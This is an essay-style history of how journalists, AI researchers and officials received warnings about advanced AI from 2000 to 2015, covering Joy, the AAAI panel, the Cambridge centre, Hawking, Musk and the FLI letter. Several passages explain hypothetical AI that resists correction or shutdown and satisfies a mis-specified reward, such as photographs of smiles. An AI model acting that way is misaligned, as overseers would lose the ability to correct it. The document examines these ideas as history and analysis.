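# How press and policymakers received public warnings about advanced AI before 2022

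## What the warnings were about, and how the idea stood before 2014

Between 2014 and 2021, well-known people and organisations warned publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous to humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, whose warnings date from 2014, are the best known. Journalists, AI researchers and government officials responded in very different ways. The idea was already decades old by 2014 and had received public attention at least three times, in 2000, 2009 and 2012.

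### The terms and the argument

AI systems in 2014 were narrow, meaning that each was built for one task or a few, such as playing Go or recognising faces. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in almost every cognitive task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers nuclear war and engineered plagues as well as AI.

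In many versions of the worry, general AI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which an AI able to improve AI sets off rapidly compounding gains in capability. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, proposed this hypothesis in 1965. According to a 2012 University of Cambridge press release, Good thought that such a machine would be the last invention people ever made and that human survival depended on building it. Later writers accepted his mechanism but concluded that building the machine could endanger human survival. Some narrow tasks mattered more to them than others because of this mechanism. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence can we keep it in the box* singled out the fields that control the speed and direction of technical progress, above all writing software.

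The core worry is that engineers will build a system more capable than people and give it a goal that is not quite the one they had in mind. Because it is so capable, the system would find ways to reach that goal that nobody foresaw, and some of them would harm people or use up things they need. If people tried to correct the system or switch it off, they would be interfering with its goal, and it would be able to get around their attempts.

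In the comments on *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*, a 2012 item on the technology news site Slashdot, a reader illustrated the second step with a dialogue between two AI researchers. One thinks it would be easy to make an AI friendly by rewarding it whenever it sees a human smile. The other replies that the machine would accept photographs of smiling people and, given power, would get rid of the people because they smile less reliably. The first objects that a clever machine could surely tell a person from a photograph. The second agrees that it could, but says nobody told it that the difference was important.

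The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price compared the human position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people arrange the environment to suit themselves, without any hostility to gorillas. He told the Associated Press that the danger lay in "machines whose interests don't include us" (Hui 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*). *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless 2012), a sympathetic account of a lecture on the risk by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, still described AGI as machines with self-awareness, which the argument does not need.

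Some computer scientists rejected the idea outright. Graeme Hirst, who works on software that processes human language, told University of Toronto Magazine that he could imagine a rogue hacker doing something terrible with a computer, but not a rogue robot, because computers are evil only if someone programs them to be. His argument rebuts the film version of the story, in which the machine turns on its makers, but is weaker against the smile example, in which the machine does exactly what its programmer specified.

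Price and Tallinn argued that general AI must be physically possible, since biology had already produced thinking matter in a container the size of a skull, and that it would be irresponsible to assume that computers would never reach the same level. This argument supports the possibility of general AI but gives no date for it, and Price offered only "this century or next". Tallinn also made a weaker claim, that nobody knew the probability of a catastrophe but it was above zero and so deserved attention.

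In 2014, existing AI seemed very far from the machines described in the warnings. Computers could transcribe speech, label photographs, recognise faces, trade shares and produce rough translations. Researchers had cars that drove themselves and robots that walked. But each system did only its own job, and engineers would have had to build what amounted to a new program to make one that recognised faces translate a letter. Since no one could point to a machine like the one in the warnings, people had to judge the warnings on reasoning alone, and most knew that reasoning only from films, if at all.

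### Four questions to ask of a warning

"Reception" can mean whether journalists reported a warning, whether the people who heard it believed it, whether they prioritized it over their other concerns, or whether anyone acted on it. One does not guarantee the next, as an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy illustrates.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a cover story for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had co-chaired the US President's advisory committee on information technology. He argued that these technologies differed from earlier dangers because their products could copy themselves, so one robot or microbe could become many, whereas a bomb explodes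 only once. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought an intelligent robot might be possible by then.

One of Joy's arguments came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in one passage. It describes people handing over one decision after another because machines decide better, until society is too complicated for people to run and nobody dares to turn the machines off. This is a second way people could lose the ability to correct a machine, and it requires no seizure of power, intelligence explosion or badly chosen goal.

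Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning not developing the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, not pursuing the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, later written into the 1972 international convention. He admitted that relinquishing the new technologies would be harder because companies were developing them for sale. Checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on those who broke it.

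Journalists noticed Joy's article. In July, Karin (2000), the director of a US supercomputing partnership, wrote that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy about it. By October, Dixon (2000) was asking in the subtitle of *Our Technological Future* whether the future would be "Star Trek or Terminator?"

It is harder to establish what people believed. Joy discussed his worries with colleagues before he published, and by his account few of the people who knew the subject told him he was wrong. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, said that the changes involved in humans merging with robots would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Others told Joy that this was nothing new, that experts had already written about it and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied it. They accepted that there was a danger but saw no reason to do anything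 about it. Joy is the only source for these conversations, and the remark about bioethicists fits genetics better than robots, so they are weak evidence of what people thought about AI in particular. But the people he describes neither ridiculed his worries nor became alarmed, and more proof of the danger would not have changed their response.

Very little action followed. Joy spoke at two events of the Aspen Institute, a forum for public leaders, and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject alongside its work on arms control. Research on all three technologies continued without the limits he wanted.

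### The AI researchers' own panel, 2008–09

Joy was, by his own account, a generalist on this subject. The first large group of AI specialists to take up the question publicly met eight years later. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. After some months of emails and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. They chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms.

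*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report the chairs published that August, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that had looked into these fears thought the public, novelists and futurists dwelt too much on extreme outcomes. It suggested that scientists explain publicly how unlikely those outcomes were and turn attention to problems people could work on now.

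The panel did ask for some research that people who took the warnings seriously would also have wanted. Its members agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to reduce unexpected results. Some of them wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. A separate group considered the deliberate misuse of AI, such as malicious software that learns about its victims, and urged research on defences before criminals began using such methods.

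Horvitz and Selman explained their calm by contrasting AI with the biology of 1975. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to alter genes and had recently halted their own experiments, whereas AI had advanced gradually and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. This was a sensible reason not to hurry, but only while the pace stayed the same. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency", and that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel's members as too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception was at last beginning to work and less because of the outsiders' warnings.

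The New York Times ran a front-page story about the panel in July 2009, before the interim report was out, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The chairs went on to write nearly the opposite. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, criticized the article for reading "a bit like a bad science fiction story" about computers that get too smart. The same post shows that the panel's members disagreed. One of them, David McAllester, had told the blogger that computers would definitely outthink people eventually, possibly within a couple of decades.

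The 2008–09 panel's subject made the front page, but most of its members did not believe the extreme version of the warning and gave it low priority. However, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that study, a long-running programme to examine AI's effects on society, to the panel.

### The Cambridge launch, 2012

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were Price, Tallinn and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and they meant it to study biotechnology, nanotechnology, nuclear war and extreme climate change as well as AI. They expected some ridicule. Price conceded that the ideas could sound like science fiction, but argued that this was dangerous if it kept scholars from investigating risks that might be real.

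The coverage proved him right almost immediately. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* began with "Terminator studies" and went on to mention Skynet, the computer network that wages war on humanity in the films. IT Pro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* referred to a "Terminator-style threat". Maclean's' *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines* applied the word "technophobes" to a group that included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, collected more of these headlines, including one with the claim that readers were more likely to die from robots than from cancer. According to Price, Tallinn had said he felt this way in his pessimistic moments.

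A reader of LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, made a rough count of references to the Terminator films in 16 news stories (*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, 2012). Eight stories used a picture from the films, and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist did neither. The 16 were stories that forum members had happened to link to, out of 119 sources then on Google News, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. In New Scientist, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) mentioned robots that escape control in the same sentence as nuclear war and engineered plagues, without joking about them.

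The story still reached the newspapers, and the films may well have helped. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a database of British newspapers for articles that mentioned both "existential risk" and AI. The earliest dated from 2007, and she judged that the 2012 launch brought the phrase to the media's attention. The founders had also sought attention. On LessWrong, a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the same risks, described the week as a deliberate and well-organised publicity campaign.

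The publicity persuaded some readers but not others. In *Robot uprising to be studied*, a column in a Canadian local paper, Hill found three of the centre's dangers perfectly reasonable but the robot uprising "science fiction-y". One Slashdot reader ranked AI as the least likely of the listed threats to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist". General AI did not exist in 2012, but the claim was about the future. The columnist behind Pacific Standard's *Plan Now for the Robot Apocalypse* started out joking, then visited the centre's website and wrote that it had wiped the smirk off his face. Daniel Wolpert, a Cambridge professor who was not one of the founders, said in the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts* that it was reasonable to worry about robots one day becoming more intelligent than people.

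At the time of the headlines, the centre had no staff, premises or long-term funding. Its acting manager described its progress nine months later in a post, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. Tallinn had given enough money to start the centre, a humanities institute at Cambridge had agreed to house it, and an application for a five-year European research grant had passed two rounds of review. Several prominent academics had joined its advisory board, including the geneticist George Church, the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking.

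## Hawking's and Musk's warnings of 2014 and how newspapers treated them

In 2014, Hawking warned the public about advanced AI in a newspaper article he co-wrote in May and in a BBC interview in December. Musk gave similar warnings on Twitter in August and in answer to a question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October. Journalists covered all four statements. Only Musk's October answer included a request to governments, which he made tentatively.

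### The Independent article of 1 May

On 1 May 2014, The Independent published an opinion article by Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They began with the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but that doing so could be the worst mistake in history.

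Like Price and Tallinn in 2012, they argued that no law of physics rules out machines cleverer than people, and they took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. They warned that such a machine might outsmart financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They thought AI's effects would depend at first on who controlled it, and in the long run on "whether it can be controlled at all".

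Hawking and his co-authors wrote that an explosive change was possible, not that it was likely, and they gave no date. They also expected large benefits and thought AI might help to end war, disease and poverty. Their evidence of progress was the weak point. They cited only narrow systems (self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy! and phone assistants such as Siri) and did not explain how engineers would get from these to general AI.

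In practical terms, Hawking and his co-authors wanted more research. They compared the response to AI to humanity hearing that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and replying that it would leave the lights on. They wrote that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem seriously. Five days later, a notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) described the article as a call for more research. Wei, in *We should take Skynet seriously*, quoted a slightly different version, which appealed to everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals". The article contained no request to legislators or regulators in either version. It mentioned that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but did not call for one.

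Some of the coverage was light-hearted. In TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, a picture caption joked that fans of the Halo video games knew Cortana, the character who shares her name with Microsoft's phone assistant, would never harm humanity. The article still named all four authors and repeated their examples. The writer of io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* was pleased that such a prominent scientist understood the issue and was spreading the word. But the four authors had said the mistake would be to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction, while the io9 headline applied the word to AI itself.

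### Musk's tweets in August and his answer at MIT in October

Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had less to say about why AI might be dangerous. On 3 August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute. He added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quoted a second tweet from that day, in which Musk hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Musk feared that humanity's role might be to start up its own successor, which he called "increasingly probable".

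Neither tweet included a request to governments or an argument for why AI might be worse than nuclear weapons, so anyone who wanted the argument had to find the book. Readers of International Business Times' *Elon Musk* learned only that it "involves a robot uprising", which is the danger as films portray it, not the worry about badly chosen goals.

Several journalists compared the warnings to science fiction but took them seriously because of who was speaking. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* said such comments would be easy to dismiss as too dramatic or the product of too much science fiction, but not when they came from an entrepreneur as prominent as Musk. East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) likewise said the idea sounded like a science fiction novel, "but when Elon Musk talks about the future, the world listens". Musk's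 fame got the warning into print but did not help readers judge whether it was true.

Musk returned to the subject in early October, when, according to Genethique's *Elon Musk*, he told a Vanity Fair conference that nobody realised how far and how fast AI had advanced. On 24 October he spoke at a conference that Live Science's *Elon Musk* describes as marking the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. Someone in the audience asked whether he planned to enter AI and whether it was close to being ready. He replied that people should be very careful with AI and that it was probably "our biggest existential threat". He added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He said that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. The transcript in Salon (2014) records that the audience laughed.

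In the same answer, Musk made the only request to government in any of the four statements. He said he was leaning increasingly towards "some regulatory oversight", possibly both national and international, to keep people from doing something very foolish. He did not say what a regulator should oversee, which body should do it or what it should forbid, so even an official who agreed with him would not have known what to draft. Musk was more definite when he spoke to the US state governors in 2017.

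Reporters picked up Musk's request for oversight, and several made it firmer than it was. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* said Musk "called on governments to begin regulating" the technology, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* said he thought governments needed to begin regulating AI development. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* kept the national and international levels but gave the purpose of the oversight as preventing machines "from enslaving humanity", whereas Musk's own reason had been human foolishness. It also compared the researchers to Satanists waving pentagrams.

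The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares AI research to satanic ritual* had the most mocking headline but was among the most faithful reports. It printed a transcript of the question and Musk's full answer, with his remarks about oversight intact. Readers who saw only the headline would have learned of the satanic comparison but not the rest of his position.

### Hawking's BBC interview and the replies to it

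Hawking made his best-known statement about AI when the BBC asked him about a new version of the system he used to communicate, which contained a basic form of AI that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, of 2 December, quotes him as saying that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He considered the primitive AI of the day very useful, but he feared AI that matched or surpassed people. He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

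Hawking did not ask governments to do anything about AI. In the same interview, however, he repeated a demand by the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that internet companies do more against terrorism.

In the interview, Hawking also did not address whether people could control such machines, a question he and his co-authors had touched on in May. He went straight from self-improvement to the end of the human race, without explaining why a more capable machine would harm people. Some of his critics responded to this shorter argument.

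The BBC balanced Hawking's warning with the more optimistic view of Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, a conversational program that had fooled many people into thinking it was human. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help solve many of the world's problems. But he also expected full AI within the next few decades, and he said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. He was betting on a good outcome, while Hawking had said that a bad one "could" happen, so they differed more in how optimistic they were than in what they claimed was possible.

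Four days later, *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a report for the news agency AFP, found experts divided. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, was pleased that someone from the "hard sciences" had spoken out, since she had been saying the same for years. She expected people to hand over responsibility for human life to machines step by step, as Joy had described in 2000. Bostrom said that the danger was not immediate, but that machine intelligence would eventually surpass biological intelligence and that the transition would carry significant existential risks.

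Four computing specialists disagreed. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, expected full AI to take many decades and certainly not to arrive in his lifetime. Mathieu Lafourcade, who worked on AI and language at Montpellier, found the warning "a little apocalyptic" and pointed out that chess programs beat people without being more intelligent. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and moral philosopher in Paris, called it "over the top" and said Hawking had no evidence that a technology would develop separately from humans. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, thought machines lacked the survival drive that evolution had built into people, which he considered key to AI and very hard to implement.

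These objections are not equally strong. Cohn's timetable is compatible with Bostrom's statement, because a danger can be both serious and many decades away. Ganascia was right that there was no data, though nobody could have had data about a machine that did not exist. The lack of data counts equally against confidence in the warning and confidence that all would be well. Tucker's argument would matter most if it held, but the worry about badly chosen goals does not depend on a survival instinct, since being switched off would interfere with almost any goal.

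American researchers were similarly divided. In CIO's *Stephen Hawking says AI could 'end human race'*, Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology was surprised by the negative attention, since no alarming new invention had preceded it. He suspected that phones and other gadgets had made "science-fiction-level predictions" easier for the public to believe. He said superior machines were probably decades away and people would be able to control them, as they had put safeguards around nuclear weapons. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called the danger remote but "a valid concern", and said researchers should stop and work out what they were doing if they came close to building such machines. Russell wanted researchers to start thinking about this well before then and was already organising talks and workshops for scientists.

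Moore, Abu-Mostafa and most of the people AFP spoke to agreed that the machines were far off. They disagreed about whether a distant problem deserved work now. That depends on how long the work would take, which nobody in these articles estimated. Russell's position makes sense if making such machines safe would take decades, while Abu-Mostafa's makes sense if engineers can add the safeguards later.

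Ingram, a reporter in the computing department at Imperial College London, presented Murray Shanahan, from the same department, as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook". The item repeated the BBC's account of the interview and pointed readers to a video of Shanahan briefly introducing AI. It was a mild reply that offered background more than a rebuttal.

David Dowe, a computer scientist, sided with Hawking in The Conversation. He was glad that someone so "high profile, able and credible" had raised the subject. He quoted Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, to show that the concern was older than Hawking's critics might have supposed. Solomonoff wrote in 1967 that very intelligent machines were not close, but that the dangers were serious and the problems difficult, and that many people should think about them beforehand. Dowe also warned of more ordinary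 dangers, such as faulty software in systems too fast or too small for anyone to switch off easily. He called for public discussion soon but did not propose a law.

### Film robots in the coverage

Most of these stories mention characters from films. Ingham and Mollard opened with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, followed by *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. Pasick and The Christian Science Monitor, in its October article, both compared Musk to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man in the comic books. CIO contrasted the Terminator with the AI of 2014, which had more to do with robotic vacuum cleaners.

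Like journalists, people who wanted the public to take the danger of AI seriously referred to films. Both they and people who were joking used films because readers had seen them. Hawking and his co-authors had opened their article with a film and used its title as a name for the intelligence explosion. International Business Times reported Musk as saying at MIT that HAL 9000 would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. Dowe listed three films in a sympathetic article and proposed that scriptwriters and AI researchers work out new scenarios together.

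In her University of Delaware master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Lucy Obozintsev (2018) tested how such material affects readers. She first examined 64 items about AI from three major newspapers and a cable news network. Most were positive. The two most common themes were AI as social progress and AI as a Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster that escapes its makers. She then gave students one of four articles about AI, which used the progress theme, the Pandora's box theme, both or neither. Those who read the article with both reported stronger positive emotions, but she found no other discernible effect on the students' emotions or opinions of AI. When she asked them to write about AI in their own words, their answers included threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment. Each student read only one article, and students at one university do not represent the public.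 Still, the experiment does not support the idea that frightening stories readily turned readers against AI, and it suggests that many of the students already associated AI with robots from films.

### Whether the people who warned were experts

Neither Hawking nor Musk did research in AI, and critics have held this against their warnings. Galanos (2019) made the most developed version of this criticism in *Exploring expanding expertise*, which uses the term "expanding experts" for people with undoubted expertise in their own fields who extend their authority to AI, where their knowledge is questionable. Drawing on sociological research into expertise, Galanos assembled a chronology of statements in the press between 2014 and 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galanos concluded that these statements had systematically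 shaped the view of AI as an existential threat, while experts were absent from the debate overall. Galanos recommended that policymakers bring in AI experts and that scholars study the networks connecting prestigious commentators with the new institutes for the study of future risks.

Press coverage in 2014 supports part of this. Journalists gave Musk's prominence as the reason to listen to him, and in AFP's report an anthropologist and a philosopher were the two people who supported Hawking, against four specialists in computing. The networks existed too. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, according to the University of Cambridge notice, and they named it in The Independent as one of four institutes doing serious research. The biographical note under the article did not mention the connection. The connection does not affect whether the argument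 was right, but readers could reasonably have wanted to know about it.

The first of the four statements had more AI expertise behind it than the headlines showed. Russell, who signed it, was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook of the field. But the newspaper began its headline with Hawking's name, as did io9 and TechRadar. To people who read only the headlines, an article by a leading AI researcher and three physicists appeared to be the opinion of one physicist.

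AI researchers also appeared throughout the December coverage, usually to answer Hawking, though some agreed with him, including Moore, who thought the concern valid. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) responded to the excitement over Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book with a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. These scientists strongly expected that machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person sometime this century, but thought it very hard to say when. "Absence" therefore describes the newspapers of December 2014 poorly. It may describe the policy documents better, but a chronology can only show that officials repeated a worry after a famous person voiced it, not what they would have written otherwise.

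How much expertise matters depends on the part of the warning being judged. Physicists are well placed to judge whether the laws of nature allow a machine to outthink a brain. AI researchers knew much better how far existing systems were from doing so, although their field also had a poor record of predicting dates. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford told AFP that people had been predicting AI within 15 to 25 years since 1956, and that none of the predictions had come true. Few people had done any research on whether humans could control such a machine, which was the complaint in the May article. Galanos's criticism is fair when applied to Musk's tweets and the BBC interview, which persuaded people mainly through the speaker's fame, but much less fair when applied to the article Russell helped to write.

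### What researchers measured in the newspapers

A few striking articles can give a false idea of the press as a whole, and several research teams have measured coverage more systematically. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the claim that news media are biased against AI, using software that scores the emotional tone of a text. They found no support for the claim. Their method is of limited use here, however, because an article can predict disaster in a calm tone.

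Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, studied press coverage of AI with Fast in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in all, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI on a five-point scale, and mark any specific hopes and fears they found, including loss of control. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years.

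Coverage of AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, well before Hawking and Musk spoke, and optimistic and pessimistic articles increased together. Fast and Horvitz did not claim to know the cause, but they noted that the rise followed advances in machine learning and the newspaper's front-page story about the panel. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control also rose, to more than three times its level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found the same upward trend in five years of Reddit posts, using a program they had trained to recognise the theme.

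The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a theme as present if one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on a different theme, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. The direction of the trend is credible, especially since the Reddit result supports it, but the exact size is not.

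They also looked at which subject keywords the newspaper attached to AI articles unusually often, which bears on the fear of sounding like science fiction. "Science fiction" appeared in every period but was most strongly linked to AI in the early 1990s. By 2010–15 the typical keywords included driverless vehicles, start-ups, computer vision and "doomsday".

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) covered more newspapers over a shorter period in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. They searched USA Today, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and The Washington Post from January 2009 to September 2018 and reported 2,485 articles that mentioned AI, but their figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 equals their figure for the Los Angeles Times, so they may have counted that newspaper twice. Well over half of the articles came from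 The New York Times, so the study is less independent of Fast and Horvitz's than it looks.

Trained coders read a sample of 399 articles. They found that 52.9% discussed at least one benefit of AI and 47.6% at least one risk, and many discussed both. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, threat of 34 and science fiction of 15. The coders also rated how specifically each article discussed the risks it raised. Ratings were high for misuse, ethical problems and job losses, and low for threats to human existence and runaway machines. Journalists mentioned the danger Hawking and Musk warned about but rarely explained how it would happen.

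Chuan and colleagues sampled only about ten articles from 2014, six of them mainly about business, so their study provides little evidence about that year's coverage. They found that the few articles published before 2015 were mostly positive or mixed, and that negative ones became more frequent as coverage grew, especially in 2018.

British coverage was, if anything, friendlier to the industry. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by a company's product, announcement or initiative. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later Reuters Institute overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, described the general impression as industry-led and positive, "even uncritical". The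 American sample was similar, with 64.7% of the articles that Chuan and colleagues examined citing someone from business and 29.1% citing a scientist. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) described the public conversation as "part hype, part hysteria, part thoughtful debate", and their figures suggest that companies supplied a good deal of the hype.

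More recent research finds less enthusiastic press coverage. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading US dailies, found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors were talking about their own products. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper on why people hold back from using AI, cites a large study of headlines from around the world. Most were neutral, and more of the rest were negative than positive. Both results concern the treatment of AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how editors handled Hawking and Musk in 2014.

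The older studies, by Fast and Horvitz and by Chuan and colleagues, also measured attitudes to AI rather than to the people who warned about it. They would have counted an article that quoted Hawking with approval as pessimistic, and could have counted one that laughed at him as optimistic. Mostly optimistic coverage therefore does not show whether the press treated the warnings with respect, ridicule or indifference.

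The measurements show that the press was not mostly hostile to AI. For the warnings, the evidence is the articles themselves, and few of their writers were hostile. The writers joked in headlines and captions, but they quoted the warnings at length and usually included someone who disagreed. The 2014 stories did not start a lasting run of coverage that used the phrase "existential risk". Nerlich found more than 2,000 English-language news items since 2005 that combined the phrase with AI, but the clear increase began only around 2017.

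## The 2015 open letter and the reply from AI researchers

The next public warning came from a group that included many AI researchers. On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking for research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial. Hawking and Musk, who sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, signed it, but the letter was much milder than their 2014 statements. Several news outlets still reported it as a warning of doom. Over the next two years some prominent AI researchers, including one who had signed the letter, argued in public that fears about superintelligence were misplaced.

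### The Puerto Rico conference

The letter grew out of the first conference of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that roughly 70 researchers attended. According to FLI's *AI conference* (2015), they came from universities and companies, and experts in economics, law and ethics also took part. FLI invited no journalists and asked participants not to share anyone's remarks without permission, in the hope of a candid discussion. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both FLI and the Cambridge centre, paid for the meeting, as Ó hÉigeartaigh noted in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

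Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of Hawking's co-authors in The Independent, wrote a document on research priorities with Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford, and participants contributed to it. The Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) described Dewey as one of the document's principal authors. FLI published the document together with the letter, which briefly summarized the case for this research.

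### What the letter and its research priorities contain

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, takes about two minutes to read, and much of it describes progress in AI, including better speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and self-driving vehicles. The signatories wrote that once such systems earn money, even a small improvement is worth a great deal and attracts more investment in research. They called the potential benefits huge and thought AI might help end disease and poverty.

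The signatories came closest to a warning when they mentioned "potential pitfalls" and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does not contain the words "danger", "risk", "threat", "superintelligence" or "extinction". The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and added that researchers could start on parts of it immediately.

The longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is more specific and begins with the economy. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and studies of policies that might help people who lost their jobs, such as retraining or a basic income. They also doubted that GDP per person would still be a good measure of welfare in a heavily automated economy.

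"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," the paper that accompanied the letter, also covered law and ethics. It asked who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. It said that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It also asked how AI that interprets surveillance data would affect privacy, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to write a ban on autonomous weapons, and whether anyone could enforce such a ban.

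Russell and colleagues divided the computer science research into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means that those properties are the ones people need ("Did I build the right system?"). Security research aims to keep outsiders from manipulating the system, and control research aims to let people correct it once it is running.

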